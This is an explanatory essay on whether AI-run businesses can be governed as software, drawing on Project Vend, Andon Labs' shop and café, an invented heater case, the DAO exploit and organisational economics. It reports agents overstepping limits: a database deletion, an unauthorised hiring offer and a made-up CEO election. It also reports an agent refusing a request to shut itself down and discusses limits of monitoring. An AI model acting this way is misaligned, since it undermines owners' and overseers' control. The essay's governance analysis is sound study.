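# Can AI-run organisations be governed as software? Responsibility, liability and decision rights

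## What an AI-run organisation is, and what has to be decided about it

An AI-run organisation is a company or other body in which AI agents, not people, make the ordinary decisions, such as what to buy, what to charge, whom to hire and when to give a refund. A human may still own it. Small ones have existed since 2025, mostly as experiments. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes a draft Delaware bill that would let an AI agent serve as a company's legal manager. Nobody had introduced the bill in the state's General Assembly by 19 November 2026, when Quinn described it.

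Such an organisation consists largely of code, written instructions, permissions and logs. Some people therefore think that its owners and the state can govern it as software. They would specify what it should do, test it, limit what each part can access, record what it does, revise it, and switch it off if necessary. Others think that anything that hires, sells and causes harm needs law, ethics and someone who answers for it, as human organisations have. Whether governing it as software is enough depends on the aim, which might be to prevent a bad sale or to compensate someone whose house burned down.

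### Agents, models and swarms

A language model, such as Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, is a trained program that takes in text and produces text. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own instructions and its own record of what has happened so far. A company can run thousands of instances of the same model at once, each with different information. An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions with tools, such as an email account, a web browser or a payment card.

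In 2025 Anthropic set up an AI agent named Claudius to run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic described Claudius as a long-running instance of Claude Sonnet 3.7. It could search the web, write to suppliers through an email tool that sent no real emails, talk to customers over the office messaging system, change prices and keep notes. It needed the notes because the shop's full history would not have fitted in its context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at a time.

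When several AI agents work together, one may be the coordinator, which assigns tasks to the others. A swarm is many agents working together, with or without a coordinator. Andon Labs, the San Francisco startup that helped build the office shop, now runs larger businesses with a coordinator. A lead agent acts as chief executive while sub-agents handle procurement, customer messages and logistics (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*).

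A swarm of agents can do far more work than a person could follow. If 10,000 agents work on one problem for 88 hours, that is 880,000 agent-hours. A person who read at the speed the agents worked, for 2,000 hours a year, would need 440 years to read it all.

An agent is distinct from the model it runs on, though "the AI" can mean either. Anthropic twice replaced the model that Claudius ran on and still treated Claudius as the same shopkeeper. It later gave Claudius a boss, a separate agent running on the same model. A flaw in a model can therefore appear in every agent that runs on it, including agents meant to check the others.

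### Four steps of AI control

Organisations differ in how much they leave to agents. A rough scale has four steps:

1. **A human firm uses agents.** The agents search, draft and process, and employees decide.
2. **Agents manage under human executives.** The agents make routine decisions, and people approve the ones that matter most, such as spending or dismissals.
3. **Agents manage for a human owner.** No human takes part in ordinary management, but someone owns the body and can change its instructions or shut it down.
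4. **No human has any power over the body.** Nobody can instruct it, correct it or stop it.

An organisation counts as AI-run from step two upwards. Step four is still speculation. *What if Organizations Ran Themselves?* (Benedict, 2025) imagines a swarm that trades shares, takes over companies and breaks market rules while its owners stay anonymous behind a blockchain, a shared ledger that lets people transact without giving their names. This is strictly step three, since a hidden owner may still be able to shut the swarm down, but the difference may not matter much to a regulator with nobody to question or fine. Benedict also expects that an AI with enough resources could eventually found such an organisation itself, in which case there might be no owner to find.

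The scale works better for single decisions than for whole organisations, because existing businesses are at different steps for setting prices, making purchases and dismissing staff.

### Project Vend

Anthropic's office shop, Project Vend, started as a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and decided when to reorder. Staff from Andon Labs filled the fridge and, without telling Claudius, also acted as the wholesaler.

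The shop lost money. Claudius passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that it had made up. It sold tungsten cubes, which had become an office craze, at a loss. When an employee questioned its 25% staff discount, given that nearly all its customers were staff, Claudius announced an end to discount codes but offered them again within days. On 1 April 2025 it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, and Anthropic could not say exactly what had triggered this.

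The second phase went better, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the changes: newer models, a customer database, a permanent view of what each item had cost, and two more agents. Clothius made merchandise, and Seymour Cash was the chief executive. Claudius still had no way to pay for anything, so every purchase went through a human, which puts spending at step two of the scale.

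Anthropic doubts that the chief executive deserves the credit. Although discounts fell by about 80% after Cash arrived, Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits. It had many of the same blind spots as Claudius, which Anthropic attributes to their shared model. A procedural rule that made Claudius look up prices and delivery times before quoting them helped more. This is some evidence for the software view, since a revised instruction fixed a business problem that a new layer of management had not.

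Other failures concerned the limits of the agents' authority and of the law:

- Claudius and Cash were both ready to enter a contract, proposed by an engineer, that fixed the price of a January purchase of onions in advance. A staff member had to tell them that a US law of 1958 bans such contracts.
- After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the person who had reported it as a security guard. It had no authority to employ anyone, and the $10 an hour that it offered was well below California's minimum wage.
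- During a vote on a name for the chief executive agent, an employee called Mihir became mixed up in the result, and Claudius announced that he had been elected to the post. The people running the experiment had to take control back.

In each case a human noticed and stepped in. The test was also harsher than most shops face, because the customers were colleagues playing tricks. But when Anthropic handed the system to reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, they also found ways to get things for free.

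### A shop and a café

In April 2026 Andon Labs took a three-year lease on a real shop in San Francisco and put an agent called Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, in charge. It gave Luna $100,000, a company card, internet access and instructions to run the shop at a profit. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff.

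Accounts differ on how much Luna decides alone. *On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market blog post written in Luna's name, says the agent makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input, and turns to "the Board" when it gets stuck. A reporter from the news site SFGate, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), had the impression that humans rubber-stamp everything. One of the clerks said it was almost as if he ran the store himself, alongside an AI with a checklist. He sometimes ignores Luna's requests when he doesn't want to leave the shop floor. The blog post comes from an interested party and the reporter visited only once, so neither account settles the matter.

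The best documented decision is a dismissal in August 2026. A worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but lost track of it. Luna issued warnings and arranged training, but went no further until Andon Labs told it to search its memory for its own rules and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and humans at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs, not Luna, is the staff's legal employer and guarantees their pay. Andon Market's website has called Luna "Owner", but Luna is not the owner in any sense that a court would recognise.

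The shop has made sales but no profit. By September the $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and according to SFGate, revenue was far below the cost of running the AI. Luna was still managing the shop in mid-November.

The café, in Stockholm, also opened in April 2026. Its agent, Mona, runs on Google's Gemini and started with $21,000. Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with bakeries, while human baristas made the coffee and took instructions over a messaging app. It was much worse at daily ordering. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs on the first week's stock, which included 120 eggs, although the café had no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven, but the staff explained that they would probably explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes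 for sandwiches that called for fresh ones. The baristas put its odder purchases on a shelf they named the "Hall of Shame".

Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, adds 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins to the list, and cites an Andon Labs employee's guess that this happened because old orders drop out of Mona's context window, leaving it with no record of them. By May the café had taken $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, some of it on one-off setup costs. It passed a Swedish labour inspection, but its finances have not recovered since. On 12 November Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reported that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the AI cost at least as much as the café took in.

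Duet argues in *Why autonomous AI demands a new model of organizational authority* that Luna and Mona failed because of poor governance, with unclear boundaries and too little oversight. It recommends that a company keep a written record of what each agent may do. This argument fits the case of Claudius and the security guard well, but it fits Mona's egg order less well, because Mona was allowed to order food and a record of its permissions would have confirmed this. A spending limit might have reduced the cost of the mistake.

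Losing money is also weak evidence against AI management in general. Two small premises with high fixed costs might well have failed under a human manager, and Project Vend improved considerably within a year. Lichtenberg reports that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told a *Fortune* conference in June 2026 that he doubts humans could now do much better at the vending business. He also said that agents do worse as the operation gets messier. Andon Labs began offering its platform to outsiders through a waiting list in September 2026, so there will probably be more of these businesses.

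Before the *Fortune* conference, Andon Labs let about 25 of the magazine's journalists give orders to a purchasing agent called Vendo. One journalist told it to terminate itself and hand control back to a human, and it refused. An agent that shuts down whenever a customer asks would be useless, and Andon Labs could presumably have stopped the program from outside, so the refusal is less alarming than it sounds. To judge how well Vendo was controlled, one would need to know who had the authority to stop it and whether it would have obeyed that person.

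### The heater company

None of these businesses has done serious harm, so an invented case is more useful for thinking about responsibility. In it, a company of forty agents with one human owner sells heaters. Before the company relists a heater that has been off sale for repair, three checking agents vote on whether the repair is certified and, separately, on whether there are no open complaints. The company relists the heater if a majority votes yes on each question.

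| Checking agent | Is the repair certified? | Are there no open complaints? |
|---|---|---|
| X | Yes | Yes |
| Y | Yes | No |
| Z | No | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes |

The heater goes back on sale and causes a fire that costs $2 million. Only X had answered yes to both questions. If the company had asked each agent whether the heater met both conditions, the vote would have been two to one against. It then emerges that one agent in the company knew a part had been changed and another had reports of overheating, but neither had told the other.

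Who is responsible? The word covers at least five different things.

*Causal responsibility* means having helped cause the harm. Y's vote on the certificate was causally responsible, because without that vote the heater would have stayed off sale.

*Moral responsibility* means deserving praise or blame for what one did. An owner who had read the overheating reports and left the heater on sale would deserve blame. People disagree about whether software can deserve any, and about whether the forty agents together might form a group agent, meaning an organised group that acts on aims and judgements of its own.

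*Accountability* is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can question it and impose consequences. A product safety regulator might require the owner to explain the voting rule and fine the company if the explanation is poor.

*Liability* means having to pay or be punished under the law for a harm or breach. It can exist without moral fault, so a court might order the company to pay the $2 million even if its owner had done nothing wrong.

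A *decision right* is the recognised authority to propose, approve, carry out, check or stop a kind of decision. In the heater company, the three checking agents jointly hold the right to approve a relisting.

Different parties can hold these at the same time. When the San Francisco shop dismissed the worker who had been late, Luna had the right to propose the dismissal and Andon Labs had the right to approve it. Had the dismissal been unlawful, the worker's claim would presumably have been against Andon Labs as the employer, however much of the reasoning Luna had done. The software view fits decision rights best, since a permission setting can stop an agent from relisting anything, and good logs would help to trace the causes of the fire. It is less clear how permission settings or logs would help with the $2 million.

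## The argument for governing an organisation as software

The argument for the software view has five premises, and the last is also its conclusion.

1. The organisation's roles, rules and records exist as code, prompts, model weights and logs.
2. People can read, test, version, restrict, roll back and stop these things.
3. Whoever controls them therefore controls the organisation's conduct.
4. A court or regulator can make whoever controls the conduct answer for it.
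5. So software governance is enough, and nobody needs a separate theory of organisations.

A prompt is the written instruction an agent works from. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that a model uses to produce its answers. Versioning something means keeping every past state of it with a record of the changes, and rolling it back means restoring one of those states.

Benedict comes close to this position. He wants governance "embedded in code", publicly auditable records for any autonomous organisation that trades or holds assets, and a "kill switch" that regulators could use if the organisation's trading threatened a market. But he also wants policymakers to assign accountability and clarify decision rights, so he stops short of endorsing premise 5.

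### What the owner of a human firm cannot do

Most of the appeal lies in premise 2. Each power has a counterpart in a human firm, and the counterpart is usually weaker.

| Power | In an AI-run organisation | In a human firm |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Open the exact instructions an agent had when it decided | Read the job description and the emails, and guess at the rest |
| Test | Give the agent a thousand invented complaints before launch | Hold an interview, call referees, set a probation period |
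| Rerun | Repeat a decision with one fact changed | Ask the manager why |
| Version | Compare today's instructions with last month's | Compare policy manuals, though habits change without a record |
| Restrict | Remove the tool for making refunds | Forbid refunds and discipline whoever makes one |
| Roll back | Restore last month's settings | Retrain or replace staff |
| Stop | Shut down every running instance | Dismiss people, with notice and pay |

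The biggest advantage is probably that software can be rerun. Suppose the owner of the heater company wants to know why agent Y accepted the repair certificate. The owner can show Y the same documents 200 times, and then another 200 times without the technician's signature. If Y accepts the certificate 190 times with the signature and 12 times without it, the signature mattered. The owner could only ask a human manager, who might answer sincerely and still be wrong about their own reasons. The manager would also know by then that a house had burned down, which could affect their answer.

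Dwarkesh Patel takes the idea much further in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025). He imagines replacing all of Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The copies would review code, answer customers and pass what they learned back to a central model. The firm could also copy a whole successful team and put the copies to work on a thousand projects. Human firms cannot copy themselves this way, and Patel, following the writer Gwern Branwen, thinks this is why the best ones have not multiplied and taken over. He expects such a firm to have no internal principal–agent problem, the tendency of people who act for someone else to pursue their own aims.

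Patel is writing about future AI that can do almost any job, and he is only 25% sure that his picture is roughly right. Parts of that picture also count against governing firms as software. He expects the AI copies to communicate through latent representations, the numbers inside a model, rather than sentences. The firm could log these messages, but its owner could not read them. He also expects a worse principal–agent problem, because the AI executives would know everything about the firm while outside shareholders would know as little as they do now. His essay makes a good case that AI-run firms will be easy to copy, but its case that owners will control them is much weaker.

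### A prompt is not source code

Premise 1 is mostly true, but people, buildings and paper documents are not files. Luna's shop in San Francisco, for example, has human clerks and a three-year lease.

Premise 2 is harder to defend, and the first problem is the word "read". In an ordinary program, a line that blocks refunds above $50 blocks all of them, and a programmer who reads the line knows this. The same rule in a prompt only makes such refunds unlikely. Inspecting the model's weights does not help, because they are a long list of numbers with no rule about refunds in it. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this.

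Prompts also leave a lot out. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, drew up 60 plausible requirements for three jobs: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. They gave models prompts that stated half of a job's requirements and checked the output against all of them. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. Prompts are quicker to write when models fill such gaps, but some of the organisation's rules are then default behaviour that nobody wrote down.

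Default behaviour can change when a model is updated. When Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models, performance got worse in 22.9% of cases, and drops of more than 20% were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, made it 48% less likely to produce text that a reader could skim. Stating every requirement did not solve the problem, because accuracy fell by as much as 19% as the list of requirements grew. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably handle long prompts better.

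Even an unchanged model may answer the same request differently. *The Unseen Variable* describes a test in which Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent a model the same request 1,000 times with its randomness setting at zero and got 80 different answers. The company's explanation, relayed by Willison (2025), is that a server processes requests from many users in batches, whose size varies with how busy the server is. Batch size affects the order in which the model adds numbers, and therefore the rounding, and a tiny rounding difference can change which word the model chooses. With corrected software, all 1,000 answers were identical. The correction slows the model, however. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for its own version, against 61.5% for the original.

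An owner who wants repeatable agents can therefore have them, with some drawbacks. A repeatable agent gives the same answer to the same words, but it may still respond differently to a customer who writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Rabanser and colleagues tested such rewordings on 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Most of the models coped well when tools broke or data arrived in a new format, but many had trouble when the same instruction was worded differently. This is a deeper problem for premise 2 than the rounding, because even if an agent is repeatable, its owner can't work out from the prompt how it will respond to a sentence it has not seen before.

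### Updates, copies and contracts

Version control covers only the files the organisation holds. Luna and Mona run on models owned by Anthropic and Google, and Yang and colleagues note that providers sometimes change a model without telling the developers who use it. The owner may therefore have a complete history of the prompts but no control over the model that processes them.

An agent's settings are easy to roll back, but its effects outside the software are hard to reverse. Andon Labs could restore the instructions that Mona had before the egg order, but the café would still own 120 eggs. An agent's stored notes fall somewhere in between. If a shop agent promises a customer a delivery on Friday, and the owner then restores the agent's memory from the day before the promise, the shop loses its record of the promise but still owes the customer the delivery.

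An owner can stop the agents when they know where every instance is running, as the owner of a small shop normally does. This is less certain if an agent can rent computing power or is built on an open-weight model, whose published weights anyone can copy and the developer cannot recall. Shutting down the agents also leaves the company's debts in place, including refunds, rent and wages.

### Testing without determinism

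Defenders of the software view can answer much of this well by pointing out that firms have always governed employees whose behaviour nobody could predict exactly. An owner needs to know how often an agent fails and how much loss a failure can cause, and can know both even if the agent is not deterministic.

Testing can show how often an agent fails. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. An owner who sees no failures in 30,000 such tests can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. Copies of an agent could complete that many tests quickly, which would be impractical for a human manager.

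How an agent's failures are spread across tasks matters as well as how many there are. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and scored an agent's consistency on it as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is now the share of runs in which the agent succeeded. They then averaged the scores over all tasks. An agent that succeeds four times in five at every task scores 0.36. An agent that always succeeds at four-fifths of the tasks and always fails at the rest has the same success rate but scores 1. The second agent's owner can find the tasks it fails and give them to someone else. That wouldn't help the owner of the first agent, which is equally likely to fail at any task.

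The real models resembled the erratic agent more than an owner would like. All 15 had low consistency, and overall reliability improved only a little over 24 months, while accuracy rose quickly. In simulated customer service, the newest models broke explicit rules far less often than the older ones, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common breaches.

Narrow permissions limit the damage a failure can do. If an agent has no means of spending more than $500, its owner can rely on that limit without understanding the agent, however oddly it behaves.

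The reply reaches a long way, then, but it has limits:

- **Tests must resemble the real work.** Customers choose what they write, and some of them are looking for whatever the tests missed, as Anthropic's staff did with Claudius. Rabanser and colleagues left deliberate attacks out of their study.
- **Rare disasters need too many tests.** US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. By the formula above, it would take three billion clean hours to show this by testing alone.
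- **A permission covers good and bad decisions alike.** The heater company's checking agents had to be able to approve relistings, and the dangerous relisting was one of them.
- **Separate tests can miss what agents do together.** X, Y and Z might each pass every test, and the voting rule could still put the heater back on sale.

A bank also governs its tellers roughly this way, by sampling their work, capping the amounts and auditing the records. If the software view depends on these methods, premise 5 looks weaker, because they came from managing people.

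### Control in several hands

Premise 3 treats "whoever controls" the files as one person. Hanze Dong, in *When Execution Is No Longer Human* (2026), calls control over an agent's prompt, tools, memory and evaluation "architectural power", and argues that whoever is formally in charge may not hold it. In his example, several departments of a drug company share a research agent. The scientists want novelty, the finance team wants weak projects to end early, and the compliance team wants stronger evidence. An engineer who adjusts how the agent treats negative results could end a project without the authority to do so.

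Dong concludes that governing agents is a different kind of problem from governing software. When code fails, its owner can check whether it followed the specification, but the owner of a failed agent also has to find out who shaped its behaviour, which may be several people in different companies. The model's provider controls the weights, the owner controls the prompt, and customers supply much of the text that the agent acts on.

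This weakens premise 3 but does not refute it, because an owner could concentrate most of these powers in one person. Premise 4 would still need its own argument, since a person can control something without being able to foresee the harm it does.

### "Code is law"

The idea that software can regulate people as law does is older than AI agents. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig stated it in *The Code Is the Law* (1999) and developed it in an essay for *Harvard Magazine*, *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace* (2000). He argued that the internet's design constrains what people can do, much as statutes do. For example, whoever designs an online identity check decides how much privacy visitors have, because the check could confirm only that a visitor is an adult or also reveal the visitor's name, address and occupation.

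Lessig meant "code is law" as a warning, though people sometimes quote it as a proposal to let code replace law. "People write the code," he pointed out, and if the public took no part in their choices, private interests would make those choices alone. He thought the law should sometimes step in. One of his examples was RealJukebox, a music program that secretly reported on its users to the company that made it.

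The DAO, a 2016 investment fund, tried to replace law with code. Its name stood for "decentralised autonomous organisation", and it ran as a program on Ethereum, a blockchain with its own currency, ether. Members bought tokens with ether and voted on what to fund. The DAO had no directors and used no AI. Under its terms, no other document could add to the obligations in the code. *Fortune* (2016) explained that the membership agreement therefore permitted, in principle, any transaction the code made possible.

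A member who wanted to leave The DAO could call a function named "split", which moved the member's share into a new "child" fund. The function paid out before it updated the member's balance. On 17 June 2016 an attacker exploited this by calling split again from inside split, collecting the same share many times in a single transaction. Vitalik Buterin (2016) announced the attack in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re: DAO Vulnerability* while it was still going on. David Gerard, a critic of cryptocurrencies, puts the loss at $50 million. He adds that five days earlier a representative of Slock.it, the company behind The DAO, had declared The DAO's funds safe from this kind of bug. Nobody could repair the code in time, because the members needed two weeks to agree on any change.

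Whether this was theft depended on what the rules were. In an open letter circulated on a mailing list (nettime's substance investor, 2016), someone claiming to be the attacker thanked The DAO for 3,641,694 ether, described the money as a reward that the code offered for splitting, and cited The DAO's own terms. Nobody has verified who wrote the letter, but its reading of those terms was hard to fault, since the code had run exactly as written.

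The child fund's rules stopped the attacker from withdrawing anything for about 27 days, which gave everyone else time to debate a response. Buterin's announcement included a proposal for a "soft fork", under which miners, whose computers add entries to the ledger, would refuse any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its child funds. A week later, Péter Szilágyi (2016) remarked in *DAO Wars* on the "surprising amount of debate" needed to reach agreement. The soft fork never took effect.

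That left a "hard fork", a change to the ledger itself. In *To fork or not to fork*, a post on the Ethereum Foundation's blog, Jeffrey Wilcke (2016) wrote that neither the foundation nor any other single body could make the decision, and that "no decision is the right one". A poll would determine whether Geth, one of the main programs for running Ethereum, adopted the fork by default. Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* reports 87% in favour, though the poll weighted votes by the amount of ether each voter held.

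On 20 July the fork moved about 12 million ether into a recovery contract, where members could exchange 100 tokens for one ether. Roughly 85% of miners adopted the fork, according to Buterin's *Hard Fork Completed* (2016). A minority who regarded the original ledger as "absolute truth" kept it running under the name Ethereum Classic.

The fork was a software patch, but people outside the organisation chose to apply it after a political dispute, and The DAO's code did not settle which of them had the right to do so. A defender of the software view might still call the fork a successful rollback. It worked only because the ether was still on a ledger that those people could rewrite, and damage such as a burned house cannot be reversed that way.

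The DAO's code was public and deterministic, yet its members did not know what it allowed. The weakness of software governance is therefore hard to blame on the unpredictability of language models. On the day of the attack, Buterin advised developers to avoid contracts holding more than about $10 million until they had better tools for catching bugs, which would cap losses instead of relying on the code to be correct.

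### Schneider's change of mind

Nathan Schneider, who studies how online communities govern themselves, spent years working on deterministic software. He and his collaborators proposed "modular politics", an approach in which a community would assemble its government from fixed components. For example, it might install a referendum module and authorise it to remove an administrator. He thought the base layer had to be deterministic because otherwise power would shift to whoever had the technical skill to run the server.

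Schneider (2026), in *Constitutional agents for online governance*, reluctantly reverses this. Rigid rules invited people to follow the letter of the rules while defeating their purpose, and organisations on one blockchain platform suffered "nightmarish gaming and hacking". Complicated modules also favoured the technical experts whose power they were meant to limit. Schneider now suggests that each community write a constitution in plain language and have an AI agent interpret and carry it out. He was partly persuaded by Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, the 2026 version explains at length the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants, because Anthropic hopes that a model that understands the reasons will handle new situations better than one that has only learned rules.

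An agent that interprets a constitution is still software, but the community would govern it largely as people govern officials, by explaining what the rules are for and overruling it when it gets them wrong. This differs considerably from premise 5. It also brings back a weakness that rigid code does not have, because people can persuade an agent to change its mind. Claudius declared an employee elected as chief executive, which a simple vote counter would not have done.

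Schneider allows for this by keeping some fixed checks on the agent. Members can reverse the actions of his prototype, Govbot, by a supermajority vote, and Govbot cites the part of the constitution it relied on for each action. He has online communities in mind, where many mistakes are easy to undo. But a veto would come too late for a company that had already shipped the heater.

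## Who may decide what: dividing authority between people and agents

If someone can veto the heater only after it has shipped, that decision right is in the wrong place. Economists studied where to place such rights long before AI agents existed, mostly by looking at firms whose managers spend other people's money.

### Management and control

*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) divides a decision into four steps: proposing it, approving it, carrying it out, and monitoring the results and setting rewards. The same people usually propose decisions and carry them out, so the paper groups those two steps as decision management. Approving and monitoring make up decision control.

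Whether a firm should separate making decisions from approving and monitoring them depends on who loses money when a decision goes wrong. A café owner who orders too many eggs pays for them and will probably order fewer next week. A hired manager who makes the same mistake loses very little. Fama and Jensen argue that organisations run by hired managers survive because other people approve and monitor what the managers do. They find this arrangement in large companies, big professional partnerships, mutual funds and non-profits. The separation applies to each decision, so one person can propose purchases and approve dismissals, as long as nobody has sole control over either. Auditors likewise advise firms not to let the person who sends out bills also record the payments.

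An AI agent never bears the losses, because it has no money of its own. By Fama and Jensen's reasoning, an AI-run organisation should therefore always separate management from control. In the heater company, the steps might fall like this:

| Step | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Propose | Ask to put a repaired heater back on sale | A sales agent |
| Approve | Vote on the certificate and the complaints | X, Y and Z |
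| Carry out | Publish the offer | The sales agent |
| Monitor | Follow up complaints and check that the voting rule works | Nobody, until the fire |

The company has separated selling from approving, but it has assigned no one to the last step and given approval to the wrong agents. Fama and Jensen stress that some knowledge is hard to pass on, so each step should go to whoever already has the knowledge it needs. One agent had the information about the changed part and another had the overheating reports, but neither had any authority over the relisting. Sending a file between agents takes almost no effort, but the company had no rule requiring it. The owner could fix this by letting the agent that receives complaints block a relisting.

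Fama and Jensen also discuss the unusual firm in which one owner bears the losses but leaves management to others. Control can then be "direct and simple", because the owner personally approves and monitors the important decisions. The heater company has such an owner. But they add that in a complex firm the knowledge needed for control is spread among many people, so the owner has to delegate part of the control too.

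Colleagues in a human firm monitor one another. Fama and Jensen think they do so because a good reputation raises their future earnings. AI agents have no careers, and agents built on the same model may overlook the same mistakes, as Claudius and its chief executive did. Dividing duties between two agents is therefore probably a weaker check than dividing them between two people.

### What pay and supervision do for human managers

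Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that the usual remedies for principal–agent problems (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) might not work on AI agents, because agents make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open which methods are off limits, when the agent should ask for consent, and whether it may pass work to other agents.

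A human manager would fill many of these gaps unprompted, partly from habit and partly because a bonus or a dismissal might depend on it. Duet similarly argues that an employee brings judgement, caution and "skin in the game", which the organisation has to supply from outside for an agent. Writing a bonus into an agent's prompt might change what it does, but the agent would have no use for the money. The model's developer shaped the agent's aims through training, usually before the owner was involved.

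An agent's owner can log everything it does, so monitoring is limited by how much time people have to read the logs.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide, and real authority as effective control over decisions. It shows that a boss who is short of time can lose real authority while keeping formal authority. Directors who sign whatever the chief executive puts in front of them have formal authority but little real authority.

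In their model, a principal (here the owner) and an agent face several possible projects that look identical at first. Some of the projects are so bad that a person who knew nothing would rather do nothing than pick one at random. The owner finds out what the projects are worth with probability *E*, and the agent finds out with probability *e*. There are then three possible outcomes:

- With probability *E* the owner is informed and picks the project the owner likes best, whatever the agent recommends.
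- With probability (1 − *E*)*e* only the agent is informed. The owner approves the agent's recommendation, because on average it is better than doing nothing.
- With probability (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*) neither is informed, and nothing happens.

The agent's choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, even though the owner could have overruled it every time.

Suppose that the owner of the heater company can read 200 decisions a day and learns enough to judge 80% of the ones read. The agents know enough to make a recommendation in 90% of cases. As the company grows, *E* falls:

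| Decisions a day | *E* | The owner decides | The agents' choice prevails | Nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.8 | 160 | 36 | 4 |
| 2,000 | 0.08 | 160 | 1,656 | 184 |
| 40,000 | 0.004 | 160 | 35,856 | 3,984 |

The owner does the same amount of work in every row and keeps every right, but the owner's share of the decisions falls from 80% to 0.4%.

The model also gives a value for the right to overrule. Let *B* be the profit from the owner's favourite project, and let *α* be the fraction of that profit the owner can expect from the agent's favourite. Leaving aside the cost of finding out, an owner who keeps the right expects *EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*. If the owner gives the right away, the agent chooses whenever it is informed, and the owner expects *eαB* + (1 − *e*)*EB*. The right is worth the difference, *Ee*(1 − *α*)*B*, because it matters only when both are informed and prefer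 different projects. If *B* is $100 and *α* is 0.95, the right is worth $3.60 per decision in the smallest version of the company and less than two cents in the largest.

Aghion and Tirole nevertheless find good reasons to give away the right to decide. Employees look harder for good projects if nobody can overrule them, and they may accept lower pay in return for independence. Having too many subordinates can even help a boss, because employees can trust an overloaded boss not to interfere. Neither reason applies easily to software. An agent needs no pay, and expecting its owner to say no probably doesn't make it search less thoroughly. The owner of an AI-run organisation can therefore lose little by keeping formal authority over everything, but this achieves little unless the owner also decides what to read.

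An owner who has not studied a proposal need not approve it blindly. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the principal (here, the owner) can verify at no cost, from soft information, which amounts to a suggestion. If the information is hard, the owner can refuse any proposal that lacks proof that the worst outcome is impossible. An agent's assurance that a heater is safe is soft information, while a repair record signed by the test laboratory is closer to hard. A simple program could refuse any relisting that lacked such a record.

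Aghion and Tirole also suggest measuring real authority, for example by counting how often a superior overrules subordinates. The count needs correcting for proposals that subordinates never made because they expected a refusal. Such a count would be useful at Luna's shop in San Francisco, where a reporter had the impression that humans approved everything. Constant approval could also mean that the agent is very good, so the owner might add a few deliberately bad proposals to the queue and see how many the reviewer stops.

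### What a review is worth

A human review pays for itself when

*p* × *L* × *c* > *k*

where *p* is the probability that the decision contains a costly error, *L* is the loss the error would cause, *c* is the chance that the reviewer catches it, and *k* is the cost of the review.

If the heater company makes 40,000 decisions a day and a reviewer paid $300 a day can read 200 of them, reviewing every decision would take 200 reviewers and cost $60,000 a day, or $1.50 per decision. A single reviewer who picked decisions at random would see 0.5% of them. If the company relists ten repaired heaters a day, that reviewer would see a relisting about once every 20 days.

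With invented but plausible figures, the day's work looks like this:

| Decision | Number a day | *p* | *L* | *c* | Value of a review | Cost of a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a customer | 37,000 | 2% | $5 | 80% | $0.08 | $1.50 |
| Give a refund | 2,930 | 2% | $50 | 80% | $0.80 | $1.50 |
| Order from a supplier | 60 | 3% | $4,000 | 70% | $84 | $1.50 |
| Relist a repaired heater | 10 | 0.01% | $2 million | 50% | $100 | $15 |

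Reviewing a relisting takes as long as ten ordinary readings. The owner should reserve the supplier orders and the relistings for a person. Together they take up 160 of the day's 200 readings. If there were not enough time for both, the orders should come first, because reviewing them saves $84 per reading, compared with $10 for the relistings.

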